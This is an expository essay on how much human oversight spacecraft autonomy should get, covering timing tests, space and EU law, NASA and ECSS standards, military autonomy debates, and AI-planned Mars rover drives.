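Even when people can intervene in time, the team has to decide whether they should. The first thing to consider is how much damage a wrong decision would do.

Standard risk scales are of limited help in choosing an oversight level because they are too coarse. Hobbs and Li reproduce the US military's scale, whose highest category, "catastrophic", covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Many spacecraft cost more than that, so every decision that could destroy one gets the same grade. The NASA scale they reproduce puts any probability up to 20% in its lowest band. ESA's debris office alerts control teams at a collision risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times smaller than the top of that band. A mission needs finer scales of its own, perhaps measured in propellant, lost observations and years of remaining life.

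Reversibility needs a separate entry because it doesn't follow from severity. A burn that wastes a little propellant is a minor mistake, but it can't be undone. Switching off the only radio could end the mission, but if a timer switches it back on the next day, the spacecraft loses only a day of contact. Designers can sometimes make a dangerous action safe to delegate by adding a timer like this.

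Human approval also isn't always the safer choice when the consequences are severe, because doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. If the link fails, a spacecraft that needs approval does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. Swarm-B's controllers set the satellite to act unless vetoed by loading the avoidance burn early. If they had lost contact, it would have manoeuvred unnecessarily, which is much better than a collision.

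How far to trust the software depends on how well engineers have verified it. Hobbs and Li put the requirement for civil aircraft electronics at around one catastrophic fault in a billion, a rate engineers normally count per flight hour. Nobody can test a neural network for a billion hours. They see run time assurance as the most likely route to certification in the near term. In this approach, a simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks each command from the complex controller and changes any that would break a safety limit, so engineers mainly have to verify the monitor.

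Rule-based software can be badly verified too. After NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, investigators found that nobody had tested the fault protection software on the actual spacecraft before launch, a lesson NASA repeats in the draft handbook. Weak verification is a reason to require a human check if the time test allows one, and otherwise a reason not to give the software the decision.

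### Workload

A single satellite requires few collision decisions. For a mission like Swarm, ESA counted several hundred close approaches a year that needed analysis. About ten were critical, and one or two led to a manoeuvre. At that rate, 1,000 satellites would have about 10,000 critical cases a year, or 27 a day.

Text from the Spanish company GMV, published by SpaceNews, gives a higher estimate of about two alerts per spacecraft per week that need an analyst's detailed attention, even after filtering. Assuming each alert takes two hours, 1,000 satellites would keep 100 analysts busy full time. GMV develops automated collision avoidance for ESA, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but even a workload several times smaller would require many analysts.

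Frakes and colleagues write that the number of close approaches grows exponentially with the number of satellites. That is probably too strong, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites, but doubling the satellites still quadruples the pairs.

Workload also affects the time test. When two alerts reach one analyst together, the second has to wait, so its *h* includes the time spent on the first. In Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, the engineering professor Phillip Cunio calls the number of autonomous systems one person can supervise "fan out". He suggests sizing the team for the worst case, when the most satellites need attention at short notice. This makes sense because busy periods tend to coincide. During the 2022 alert, the Swarm team also had to cancel and replan another manoeuvre, part of a climb to thinner air. ESA had ordered the climb because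 solar activity was making the upper atmosphere denser, which affects every satellite in low orbit.

Accuracy may be a better reason to automate collision-avoidance decisions than cost, which is the usual argument. People need hours to prepare a manoeuvre, so they have to start before the best tracking data arrive, and many of the manoeuvres they prepare turn out to be unnecessary. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a project to automate much of collision avoidance, which aims to reduce false alerts, response time and workload. Software that can decide an hour before the encounter can use tracking data that arrive too late for a human team, but if it decides wrongly at that point, nobody has time to correct it.

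Some of the workload comes from poor design, so more automation isn't the only way to reduce it. The draft NASA handbook warns that project teams have handed fault management tasks to operations staff because the software was late or too expensive, without studying the effect on cost or risk. A person may therefore be in the loop for no better reason than that the software was unfinished.

### Levchenko's risk-based legal model

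Lawyers have begun to combine similar criteria. In *Risk-Based Model for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Space Activities*, Levchenko (2026) proposes that future laws base their requirements on how autonomous the AI system is, how critical its function is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether effective human oversight is possible. Rules for testing, certification and supervision would be stricter for systems that pose greater risk.

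Her idea of "controlled autonomy" is the part closest to the time test. How much a system may do by itself would depend on the criticality of the mission, the communication delay, the chance of an operator intervening in time and the nature of the consequences. Critical operations would also need independent monitoring and a way to switch to a backup mode, conventional algorithms or human oversight. Developers and operators would have to document the reasons for their classification, and a written time calculation would be good evidence.

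Levchenko doesn't say how to weigh these factors, or whether a long delay should justify more autonomy, because nobody can intervene, or less, because nobody can correct a mistake. Her principle that greater risk brings stricter requirements suggests a reasonable answer, which is to allow autonomy where the delay makes it unavoidable but require more testing and monitoring. On that reading, software for a Mars landing would face the strictest rules and software that sorts images the lightest.

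She also wants regulators to assess the whole mission, since a reliable algorithm can still cause trouble when the link is poor or the operator is overworked. This is compatible with grading each decision separately, because the time test already includes the link and the operator.

### When a veto arrives too late

The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) and Hobbs and Li disagree about which level suits a distant spacecraft. UNOOSA's policy brief *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025) recommends a human in the loop for low-latency operations and a human on the loop, with robust safeguards, for deep-space missions "where real-time intervention ...". It also proposes an international code of practice requiring one of these two levels, and doesn't mention human out of the loop. Hobbs and Li consider a human in the loop more appropriate for discrete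 actions with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory. They suggest a human on the loop where people may be too slow to decide, and accept that out of the loop may be appropriate where regular communication isn't possible.

The UN brief would place a Mars entry "on the loop", while Hobbs and Li would place it "out of the loop". The time test supports Hobbs and Li, because the capsule lands before a veto could reach it.

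UNOOSA's rule can point to the wrong level of oversight at both low and high latency. The lunar lander has low latency, so by the brief's reasoning a person should approve its sidestep, but the approval would arrive two seconds late. A probe at Saturn is in deep space, but if its software proposes a course correction for next week, people have time to approve it. The brief's use of "latency" may include the wait for an antenna, which would make the rule work better for satellites in low Earth orbit. The rule would still leave out the deadline, which is needed to judge whether a delay is too long.

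Hobbs and Li do better because their rule for human in the loop depends on how much time the decision allows. Their other two rules need qualifying. People who are too slow to approve an action are usually too slow to veto it, so human on the loop helps only when the action must start quickly but stays reversible for longer, as with the heater. Irregular contact doesn't by itself put people out of the loop. Swarm-B had two contact windows in 39 hours, and people still made the decisions to burn and to cancel.

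UNOOSA's "on the loop" could still apply if it includes oversight at other times. During a rover drive that lasts several hours, a veto that arrives too late for the first 68 metres can still stop the rest, so people have on-the-loop control over the remainder. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous oversight, in which people review logs afterwards, but this can't help with a Mars entry because each spacecraft makes only one. People can set limits before the entry, but human in command already covers that.

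*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion article on military satellites in The Space Review, proposes reviewing logs in this way and calls it "deferred accountability". Satellites would record every autonomous decision so that commanders can audit it once communication returns. This is worth doing. But the article's main example is a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where it blames a "massive light-time delay", and light takes only about an eighth of a second to get there. If a commander can't stop that satellite in time, the delay comes almost entirely from people analysing the threat and getting approval.

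UNOOSA may be avoiding "out of the loop" because it sounds like permission to leave people out. That worry is fair, but the other label could lead a reviewer to think someone can stop the landing. The brief is right to demand safeguards under either label, as long as they suit the decision. Its two examples are automatic reversion to safe mode and a verified handover to a human operator. Halfway through a Mars entry, safe mode could interrupt the landing and destroy the vehicle, and nobody on Earth could take over in time.

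### Questions for setting a level

A team can choose the level for any decision by answering these questions in order. It should answer them again whenever the distance, the contact schedule or the software changes.

1. Does the software itself choose whether, when or how to act? If not, record a human decision and stop here.
2. On the worst delays the team expects, can an approval arrive before the action is needed? If not, go to question 4. A rover that can stop and wait passes, but a capsule in the Martian atmosphere doesn't.
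3. If no answer arrives, is waiting safer than acting? If so, and a wrong action would be serious or permanent or the software is poorly verified, put a **human in the loop** and go to question 6. Otherwise continue.
4. Can a veto arrive while people can still stop or undo the action? If so, put a **human on the loop** and go to question 6.
5. Have engineers verified the software for these conditions, and do its operating limits keep the worst permitted action to a loss the mission can accept? If so, the **human is out of the loop**. If not, the software shouldn't have this decision. People should make it in advance and load it as a stored command, or change the plan so that it doesn't come up.
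6. Can the staff examine every case at the busiest time, including the wait while they deal with other cases? If not, add staff or reduce the number of cases for decisions where a mistake would be serious, and take the milder ones back to question 5.

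## What space law, AI law and engineering standards require

An oversight level can pass all six questions and still break a law or a contract. For most civil spacecraft, no binding law sets the oversight level for individual decisions. The space treaties bind states and don't mention software. The EU AI Act regulates human oversight in detail, but its main duties probably don't apply to most flight software. The firmest requirements for human control are those that space agencies impose on their own programmes and suppliers.

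### Supervision under the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds all the major space powers. Article VI makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

This is unusual. A working group of space lawyers points out in the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) that a state normally isn't responsible for what private companies do, unless it controlled them or had a duty to prevent the conduct. In space, a company's activities count as the state's own. (The institute published the report as a contribution to debate and not as its formal position.)

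Article VIII adds that the state that registered a spacecraft keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. "Control" here has to mean legal authority more than the ability to command the spacecraft, because states keep jurisdiction and control over satellites that stopped answering commands decades ago.

Neither article requires a person to approve or watch each machine decision. Under Article VI, a state supervises the operator, usually by licensing the mission, attaching conditions and asking for reports. A regulator doesn't follow every thruster firing, even when people choose them all. The treaty's history supports this reading. Negotiators finished the text in December 1966, after the Soviet Luna 9 and the American Surveyor 1 had landed on the Moon under automatic control earlier that year, so they probably did not intend to ban such control.

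A regulator can't seriously claim to supervise a satellite if it has never asked what the satellite's software may do by itself, or if the operator has no way to withdraw the software's permissions. The treaty is therefore probably best read as requiring something close to human in command, meaning that someone with legal authority can find out what the software may do and order the operator to change it. The treaty sets no deadline for that order to take effect.

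It is also unclear which state has to supervise. The working group imagines a communications satellite with its operator in state A, the company that developed and maintains its AI in state B, the cloud server in state C and the data centre in state D. One member argued that B could be responsible, because only the developer's state may be able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others favoured the state that deploys and operates the satellite, which fits the treaty better because the operator runs the mission. But if the developer can change the software remotely, A's supervision has little effect unless the operator has to accept each update before it reaches the satellite.

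### Absolute liability and fault liability

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the launching state is liable when a space object causes physical damage. A launching state is any state that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can qualify at once, and the victim's state can generally claim from any of them. A launching state keeps that status permanently, even if the operator sells the orbiting satellite to a foreign company.

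A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The launching state can reduce or escape its liability by proving gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union settled for 3 million.

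The level of human oversight does not change a launching state's liability for damage on the ground. If the Earth-observation satellite from the earlier example falls on a house, its launching state must pay for the damage whether or not a controller approved the final burn.

A launching state pays for damage in space only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. The convention doesn't define fault, and states have hardly tested the rule. A dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, but neither government is known to have brought a claim under the convention.

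### A collision that no person chose

Suppose a company in state A operates a satellite that it launched from state B, with avoidance software from a developer in state C. The software misreads a sensor, detects debris that isn't there and fires the thrusters without a human decision. The satellite then hits one that belongs to state D.

State D can easily find a state to claim from. B is a launching state because the launch took place there. A probably is too, because it procured the launch, although the meaning of "procure" remains disputed. C probably isn't a launching state. When states negotiated the convention, Japan's delegation held that making a space object, or giving technical help with it, didn't by itself count as taking part in the launch.

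Proving fault is harder. Under the convention, only a state or a person can be at fault, so D has to trace the burn back to something people did. People program, test and deploy software, so their mistakes in that work can count. If the operator's engineers skipped an important test, D can base its claim on that, and Article VI gives D a good argument that A is responsible for them. The International Institute of Space Law working group, discussing almost the same accident, draws too sharp a contrast when it suggests that the fault might lie in the AI's programming, testing or deployment and not in the behaviour of the state or of people for whom it is responsible. The gap in liability arises when the person at fault works for a foreign developer, because A may not be responsible for that person.

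| What an investigation finds | Is anyone at fault? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knew that the sensor misread and used the software anyway | Yes, the operator | A, and possibly B as the other launching state |
| The operator tested carefully, set sensible operating limits and could not have foreseen the failure | Probably not | D |
| The developer in C concealed a defect | Yes, but A and B may not be responsible for the developer | D, unless it can recover from the developer in a national court |
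| The operator kept no record of why the software fired | Nobody can tell | D, because it has to prove fault |
| Controllers had a contact window in which to cancel, but nobody was on duty | Arguably the operator | Depends on what a careful operator would have done |

The oversight level matters as evidence of care, but it doesn't settle any of these outcomes. Letting software act alone isn't in itself a fault under the convention, and approval from a controller who saw only a misleading display wouldn't excuse the operator. Still, an operator that can produce its time calculation, tests and reasons for leaving people out of the loop is in a much stronger position than one that never considered the question. Voluntary standards can also matter, because whoever judges the claim needs some measure of what careful operators do.

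Even a strong claim may end in negotiation. D has to present it through diplomatic channels. If negotiations fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision binds them only if they have agreed that it will.

### Proposals for liability and logging

The working group recommends that operators keep "supervisory control", particularly in high-risk missions, and that experts review military systems before deployment. It admits that signal delays make real-time intervention impractical, so supervisory control can't always include a veto. It also recommends decision logs, clear chains of command and fail-safes against unapproved actions. In its chapter on personal data, it adds that the logs should explain automated decisions so that operators can understand and challenge them.

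The working group also proposes that purchase contracts require suppliers to document risks and tests when they deliver an AI system, and to keep the documents up to date. Licensing authorities could sensibly ask for the same documents, along with a list of every decision the software may make without approval, because they can't meaningfully authorise a capability they don't know about.

The report's proposals on compensation borrow from aviation and shipping. Operators would be strictly liable, much as airlines are for injured passengers, and would have to carry insurance. An international fund would cover damage beyond the insured amount. D would then recover its loss without proving fault, but even a careful operator would have to pay for an accident it could not have foreseen. One view within the group is that AI needs no special treatment, because a bad manoeuvre by an AI system is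 a software fault like any other and existing product liability law should deal with it.

Pagallo, Bassi and Durante (2023), in *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space*, start from the law of civil wrongs on Earth. They see three ways to reform it: stricter liability for producers and operators, wider use of existing fault rules, and new schemes such as compensation funds. They draw on a 2019 report by a European Commission group on liability, which is separate from the group that defined the oversight terms. The most useful idea they take from it changes the burden of proof. If an operator didn't log information that the victim needs to prove a fact, the court presumes that fact is true.

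In the collision above, this presumption would reverse the fourth row of the table, and A would have to show that its operator wasn't at fault. It would also make the working group's logs much more valuable, because an operator that didn't keep them would be at a disadvantage. The rule would have to specify what to log and when to send it to Earth, since the collision may destroy any logs still on board.

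A fund would help when logs are not enough to resolve a case. Pagallo and colleagues describe "distributed responsibility", where individually harmless acts combine to cause damage. For example, two satellites might each follow sensible rules to dodge the same piece of debris and collide with each other.

They also expect standards for software performance to be stricter in space than on Earth in some areas and looser in others. When in doubt, they propose a "principle of equality" between machines and people. For example, they argue that a robot that has to treat a passenger's peritonitis between Mars and the Moon should match a human doctor on Earth, because demanding more could leave the patient with no treatment at all.

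Applied to satellites, this lets a court ask whether a careful human team would have made the same burn on the same data. The comparison fails when software decides too late for a human team to have prepared the burn. It would then be fairer to compare the software's decision with the one the team would have made earlier, on poorer data.

Both works support human oversight. The working group wants people to keep supervisory control wherever the risk is high, while Pagallo and colleagues argue that increasing autonomy need not reduce human control, and want more autonomy for large constellations and rovers.

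None of these proposals has changed the Liability Convention. European law has changed since 2023, but not in ways that would help D much. The Commission has withdrawn the proposed AI liability directive that Pagallo and colleagues discuss. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product but lets only individuals claim compensation, not satellite operators.

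### Does the EU AI Act apply to spacecraft?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and guard against relying on it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

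The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system with a human on the loop could comply. The article would be awkward to apply to a Mars landing, which has no safe state in which to stop. But the act ties oversight measures to the risk, degree of autonomy and context, which leaves some room for such cases.

Most flight software probably never faces this problem, because a system becomes high-risk by one of two routes and neither mentions spacecraft:

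- The AI is a product, or a safety component of one, under listed EU product laws such as those on machinery and medical devices, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment.
- The AI has a listed use, for example in recruitment, border control or the safety of critical digital infrastructure.

A satellite network that carries public communications might count as critical digital infrastructure, and some ground equipment might fall under a product law, so operators should check both. The act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The research exclusion may cover some science probes.

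Article 14 doesn't apply yet, even to systems within its scope. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### The EU Space Act and the United Nations

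The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules on safety, resilience and environmental impact, including collision avoidance, and would also cover foreign operators that serve the European market. The Commission planned for it to apply from 2030. It will become binding only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and their amendments could change the duties. A team designing a long-lived satellite should therefore track the proposal but not treat the draft as a requirement.

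States negotiated the space treaties in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The International Institute of Space Law working group wants the committee's Legal Subcommittee to set up a group on AI governance that would write guidelines in stages. These would be voluntary at first, but states could later turn them into binding agreements.

COPUOS held its 2026 session from 10 to 18 June. UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists working groups on nuclear power sources and long-term sustainability, but no group or paper with AI governance in its title. One side event covered using AI to make infrastructure resilient to disasters. Titles are weak evidence of what delegates discussed. Some papers also touch on related problems, such as how states should authorise very large constellations and how several countries can jointly regulate satellites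 that service one another.

### NASA's crew override and Europe's engineering standards

NASA's human-rating rules come much closer to setting an oversight level. They apply to spacecraft that carry crews for NASA, and suppliers must meet them when NASA writes them into a contract. The 2017 edition, NPR 8705.2C, requires that the crew be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, including an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer by hand, except during parts of the climb through the atmosphere when the loads on the vehicle mean manual steering would have no benefit.

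These rules put the crew on the loop for most automated functions, provided they have time to react. The exception is a little like the time test, since both allow for cases where taking control can be more dangerous than leaving the software in control. It may apply to the first seconds of the pad abort that Proud and colleagues graded, in which people could override the software only afterwards.

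The rules also require the spacecraft to perform functions that keep the crew alive without help from Earth. A crewed Mars mission could therefore comply even if its controllers on Earth were out of the loop, as long as the astronauts had an override. Private flights without NASA involvement don't have to meet these rules.

European standards likewise bind a supplier once the customer includes them in a contract. One example is the ECSS operability standard, which requires the ground to be able to enable and disable each autonomous function. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook*, first issued on 15 November 2024, gives guidance on selecting data and on training, testing and using learned components, but contains no requirements of its own.

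The handbook exists because engineers can't verify machine learning for critical applications against the normal ECSS software-quality requirements, which suit deterministic control software rather than systems that learn. According to ECSS, neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. The guidance doesn't cover Category A software, the most critical class, whose failure could be catastrophic, so engineers can't use it to justify giving a learned component a decision on which lives depend.

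The handbook's central design is the "safety cage", which surrounds the learned component with processes running in parallel and distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones. It is similar to the run time assurance that Hobbs and Li favour, and it suits decisions that people can't supervise. The handbook also separates explanations that make the model understandable from those that tell the user how it reached a result, and a controller who has to approve a burn needs the second kind.

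One of its rules of thumb needs care. For software that sorts cases into classes, the handbook suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding models below 0.8, while warning that the acceptable score depends heavily on the application. The score combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real events that the software catches:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

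If precision and recall are both 0.9, the F1 score is 0.9, and the software misses one real event in ten. But a model with no false alarms that misses 18 per cent of events also scores 0.9. Either model might be good enough for choosing which flood images to send first. For collision warnings, a team should set separate limits for missed events and false alarms, because a missed event can destroy the satellite, while a false alarm mostly wastes propellant.

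### Military spacecraft and meaningful human control

The US Department of Defense has a binding internal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons under certain conditions.

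The directive covers few spacecraft, because it exempts unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. It would cover a satellite that chose and attacked another satellite, but not a military satellite that relays messages, takes pictures or avoids debris, however much it does by itself.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) identifies a gap between those cases. AI can analyse surveillance data and suggest targets without being part of a weapon, and the directive doesn't cover that work. One of the paper's examples is TITAN, a US Army ground station that uses AI to combine data from many sources into targeting information. An imaging satellite could supply data to a similar process, so its software could play a part in the use of force even if the satellite is exempt as an unarmed platform.

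DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the department to stop using the loop terms altogether, partly because the right label depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. This ambiguity is a real problem when a whole vehicle gets one label, but grading each decision separately largely avoids it.

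His objection to rubber stamps is harder to answer. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as being in the loop, even if they understand nothing about the decision. He also argues that focusing on the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy blamed the crew, but accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

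DiNapoli would replace the idea of the loop with "meaningful human control", a concept from the international debate on autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on a definition. The International Institute of Space Law working group reports that one state might take it to require a human in the loop, while another might think responsible programming is enough. DiNapoli considers control meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another.

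The main disagreement is over whether a person must be able to intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross and two campaign groups, Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, include this requirement in their definitions. DiNapoli rejects it as too narrow and contrary to what states do, since many already use defensive weapons that can fire faster than a person could react.

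His definition fits a Mars landing well, because a team that has understood and tested its lander has shaped the landing even though nobody can stop it. But under the same definition, a mission team could report "meaningful human control" without disclosing that no veto is possible. A plan that mentions only human in command leaves out the same fact. A reviewer needs to know both how thoroughly people tested the software and whether anyone can still stop it.

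Testing also gives people less control over learned components than over rules written by engineers. Engineers put their own judgement into the rules they write, but people may know a learned component only by its test results. DiNapoli thinks that can be enough, and compares it to Kepler describing how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. But the planets kept moving as Kepler had observed, whereas a spacecraft may meet conditions that no test on Earth reproduced.

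## Requiring approval before the system acts: human in the loop

Even if no test on Earth can show how a learned component will behave on another planet, a mission can require a person to approve each action before the system takes it. This approach protects the spacecraft only if that person can recognise a bad proposal.

### The approval cycle

Suppose the Mars orbiter described earlier calculates at noon that it needs a 40-second burn at 18:00. With signals taking 12 minutes each way, the cycle could run like this:

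1. At 12:00 the orbiter sends its proposal: which thrusters to fire, when and for how long, the orbit it expects afterwards, and the time at which the proposal lapses.
2. It sends the evidence too: its navigation measurements, how uncertain they are, the alternatives the software rejected, and what will happen if nobody does anything. All of this reaches Earth at 12:12.
3. A navigation team works out the orbit again from its own radio tracking, with different software, and runs the commands through a simulator.
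4. At 14:12 the flight controller approves the burn, refuses it or sends back a changed version, and records the reason.
5. The approval travels to Mars with a number that identifies this exact proposal, so that it can't release a later one by mistake. The orbiter receives it at 14:24 and checks that the message arrived intact.
6. The orbiter confirms that it has accepted the approval, and the confirmation reaches Earth at 14:36. After the burn it reports what the thrusters actually did.

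By 18:00 the orbiter's measurements will be six hours old, and the orbiter may no longer be in the orbit the controller approved. Just before firing, it should therefore compare its latest estimate of the orbit with the approved one, and cancel the burn if they differ by more than a set amount.

The mission rules also have to define what happens if the controller doesn't reply. With a human in the loop, the system has to treat no reply as a refusal, because otherwise the controller only has a veto. This is easy for a rover, which can stay parked, and for most orbit corrections, which the software can propose again with updated numbers at the next contact. Where doing nothing is dangerous, people can approve a cautious default beforehand, such as a small burn that keeps an orbiter clear of the atmosphere.

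### What the reviewer has to see

The navigation team in step 3 uses its own tracking data. If the team only repeated the orbiter's calculation on the orbiter's measurements, it would catch an arithmetic error but reproduce any error from a faulty sensor. Reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacked or can test the proposal in a different way.

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. A better display gives the overseer better information, which helps mainly with the first condition. A controller whose manager expects every burn to go ahead on schedule may notice an error and still approve the burn.

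A rough calculation shows when approval is worth its cost. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *H* the harm a bad one would do. Let *f* be the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly refuses, *D* the loss from each such refusal, and *W* the average cost of waiting for an answer. Approval reduces the expected loss if

*q* *c* *H* > (1 − *q*) *f* *D* + *W*

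In an invented example, one proposal in 200 would lose the mission 100 days of observations. The reviewer refuses 2% of good proposals, which loses a day each time, and waiting for approval takes a tenth of a day per proposal. If the reviewer catches 80% of the bad proposals, approval saves 0.4 days per proposal and loses about 0.12. If the reviewer catches only 20%, approval saves 0.1 days, and the mission would be slightly better off without the review. Teams can estimate *c*, the share of bad proposals caught, by slipping flawed proposals into rehearsals and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

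### The AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove two routes that a generative AI model had planned. Human planners normally draw a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to NASA, engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this job to a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. They used Anthropic's Claude models. The AI analysed orbital photographs and terrain slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

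Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its draft and revised it. It also wrote the commands in a language that engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers.

Before transmitting the commands, the team ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA says this tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

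Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA's annotated image of the second drive shows a track very close to the planned line. The rover's navigation software can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the team had approved the route but not each turn along it. Afterwards, planners could study those turns in a visualisation tool called Caspian, which, according to NASA, shows why the rover took one path rather than another.

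NASA and Anthropic describe the human contribution differently. NASA writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route "without the input of human route planners", and it mentions no changes. Anthropic writes that the engineers made minor changes. The model had not used the rover's ground-level photographs, which showed the sand ripples beside one narrow passage more clearly, so the rover drivers split the route more precisely there. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable on this point because it is more specific and describes a limitation of the company's own product.

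The change was small, but sand can strand a rover. NASA's Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free. Nobody knows whether the model's original route would have caused trouble for Perseverance. But a simulation tests a route against the terrain in its map, so however many variables it checks, it may miss ripples that the map shows poorly. The drivers could improve the route because they had photographs the model lacked.

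JPL's engineers estimate that planning this way will take half the time, according to Anthropic. Two drives are not much evidence for that estimate, and neither organisation reports a comparison with a human-planned route over the same ground. The time saved would also not be worthwhile if it came from shortening the review.

### A final yes or no compared with repeated interaction

The rover drivers could change the route, which gave them more influence than a right to refuse it would have. Chiodo and colleagues define the difference using a concept from computability theory, the oracle machine. This is a computer that can pause at certain points and send a question to an outside source, which in their model is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. The person can also stop the machine, but stopping doesn't count as a result.

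A person who can only accept or reject a route the software has calculated gets that route or nothing. Their answer can't produce a better route, because the software computes the same function whatever they think. If the person answers one real question at the end and the software uses that answer as its output, Chiodo and colleagues call this an "endpoint action". If the person answers several real questions and the software does more work after each answer, they call it "involved interaction".

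Twenty yes-or-no questions about speed, slopes or stops can distinguish 2²⁰ routes, which is more than a million. In theory the software could list all of them at the end and let the person choose one, but the list would be too long for anyone to read.

By these definitions, the rover drivers seem to have had an endpoint action, since they edited a finished route and their version went to Mars. They could also have stepped in earlier, by settling the route through the sandy corridor before the model planned the rest, because the model ran on Earth and there was no light delay between it and the drivers. Where a decision can wait, the chance to step in during planning is a good reason to plan on the ground.

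The theory probably undervalues refusal for spacecraft. If a proposed burn is wrong, not burning is a good result, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping the machine a crucial safety role. Refusing a route is also easier than correcting it, because the reviewer only has to recognise an error rather than plan roughly as well as the software.

When software consults people repeatedly, they tire, their biases can accumulate over many answers, and a long series of small exchanges may hardly affect the outcome. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. A log of twenty answers helps explain how a route came about, but after an accident investigators may be unable to tell which answer mattered. They can identify who approved what if there was a single approval, though they may learn little about how the software reached its proposal.

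The argument is formal, with a list of failure types that draws on consultations with start-ups and earlier research. It establishes what a reviewer can contribute under each arrangement. Measuring how much reviewers contribute in practice requires experiments.

### Language models in mission planning during 2026

The December drives didn't immediately make AI planning routine. Ten months later, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) that the Perseverance team was still exploring generative AI, in this case to propose ways of steering the rover's onboard navigation.

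Another project, NAVI-Orbital, changes what people have to approve. The program, from JPL and the company Loft Orbital, runs a small vision-language model on the YAM-9 satellite, according to ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*. To make a satellite recognise a new kind of feature, engineers have traditionally written command sequences, revalidated the onboard software and uploaded new code. With NAVI-Orbital, an operator only has to edit a prompt and upload it. Its developers consider it an advantage that people who can't write command sequences could do the job.

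The shortcut also skips revalidation, which can catch mistakes. In ground tests the system classified 88.2% of 7,960 images correctly, and it had made only two live captures in orbit when ScienceAlert published its article. Errors do little harm while the software only describes images. If a description could make the satellite delete an image or change its orbit, a new prompt should go through the same review as new flight software.

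Language models may also be weak planners. *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning* (Voss, 2026) reports on a benchmark released in January 2026, in which AI agents built on language models did substantially worse than specialised solvers at tasks such as scheduling ground stations and planning observations. The agents broke constraints in long plans, couldn't handle the number of possible combinations and strayed from the laws of orbital motion. They had no task-specific training, and the models are now at least several months old, so newer ones may do better. A reviewer should still know about these errors because they are hard to spot by reading. For example, every line of a schedule can look sensible even if the whole plan would drain the battery by the third day. Conventional software can check power use against battery capacity far more reliably than a tired controller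 can.

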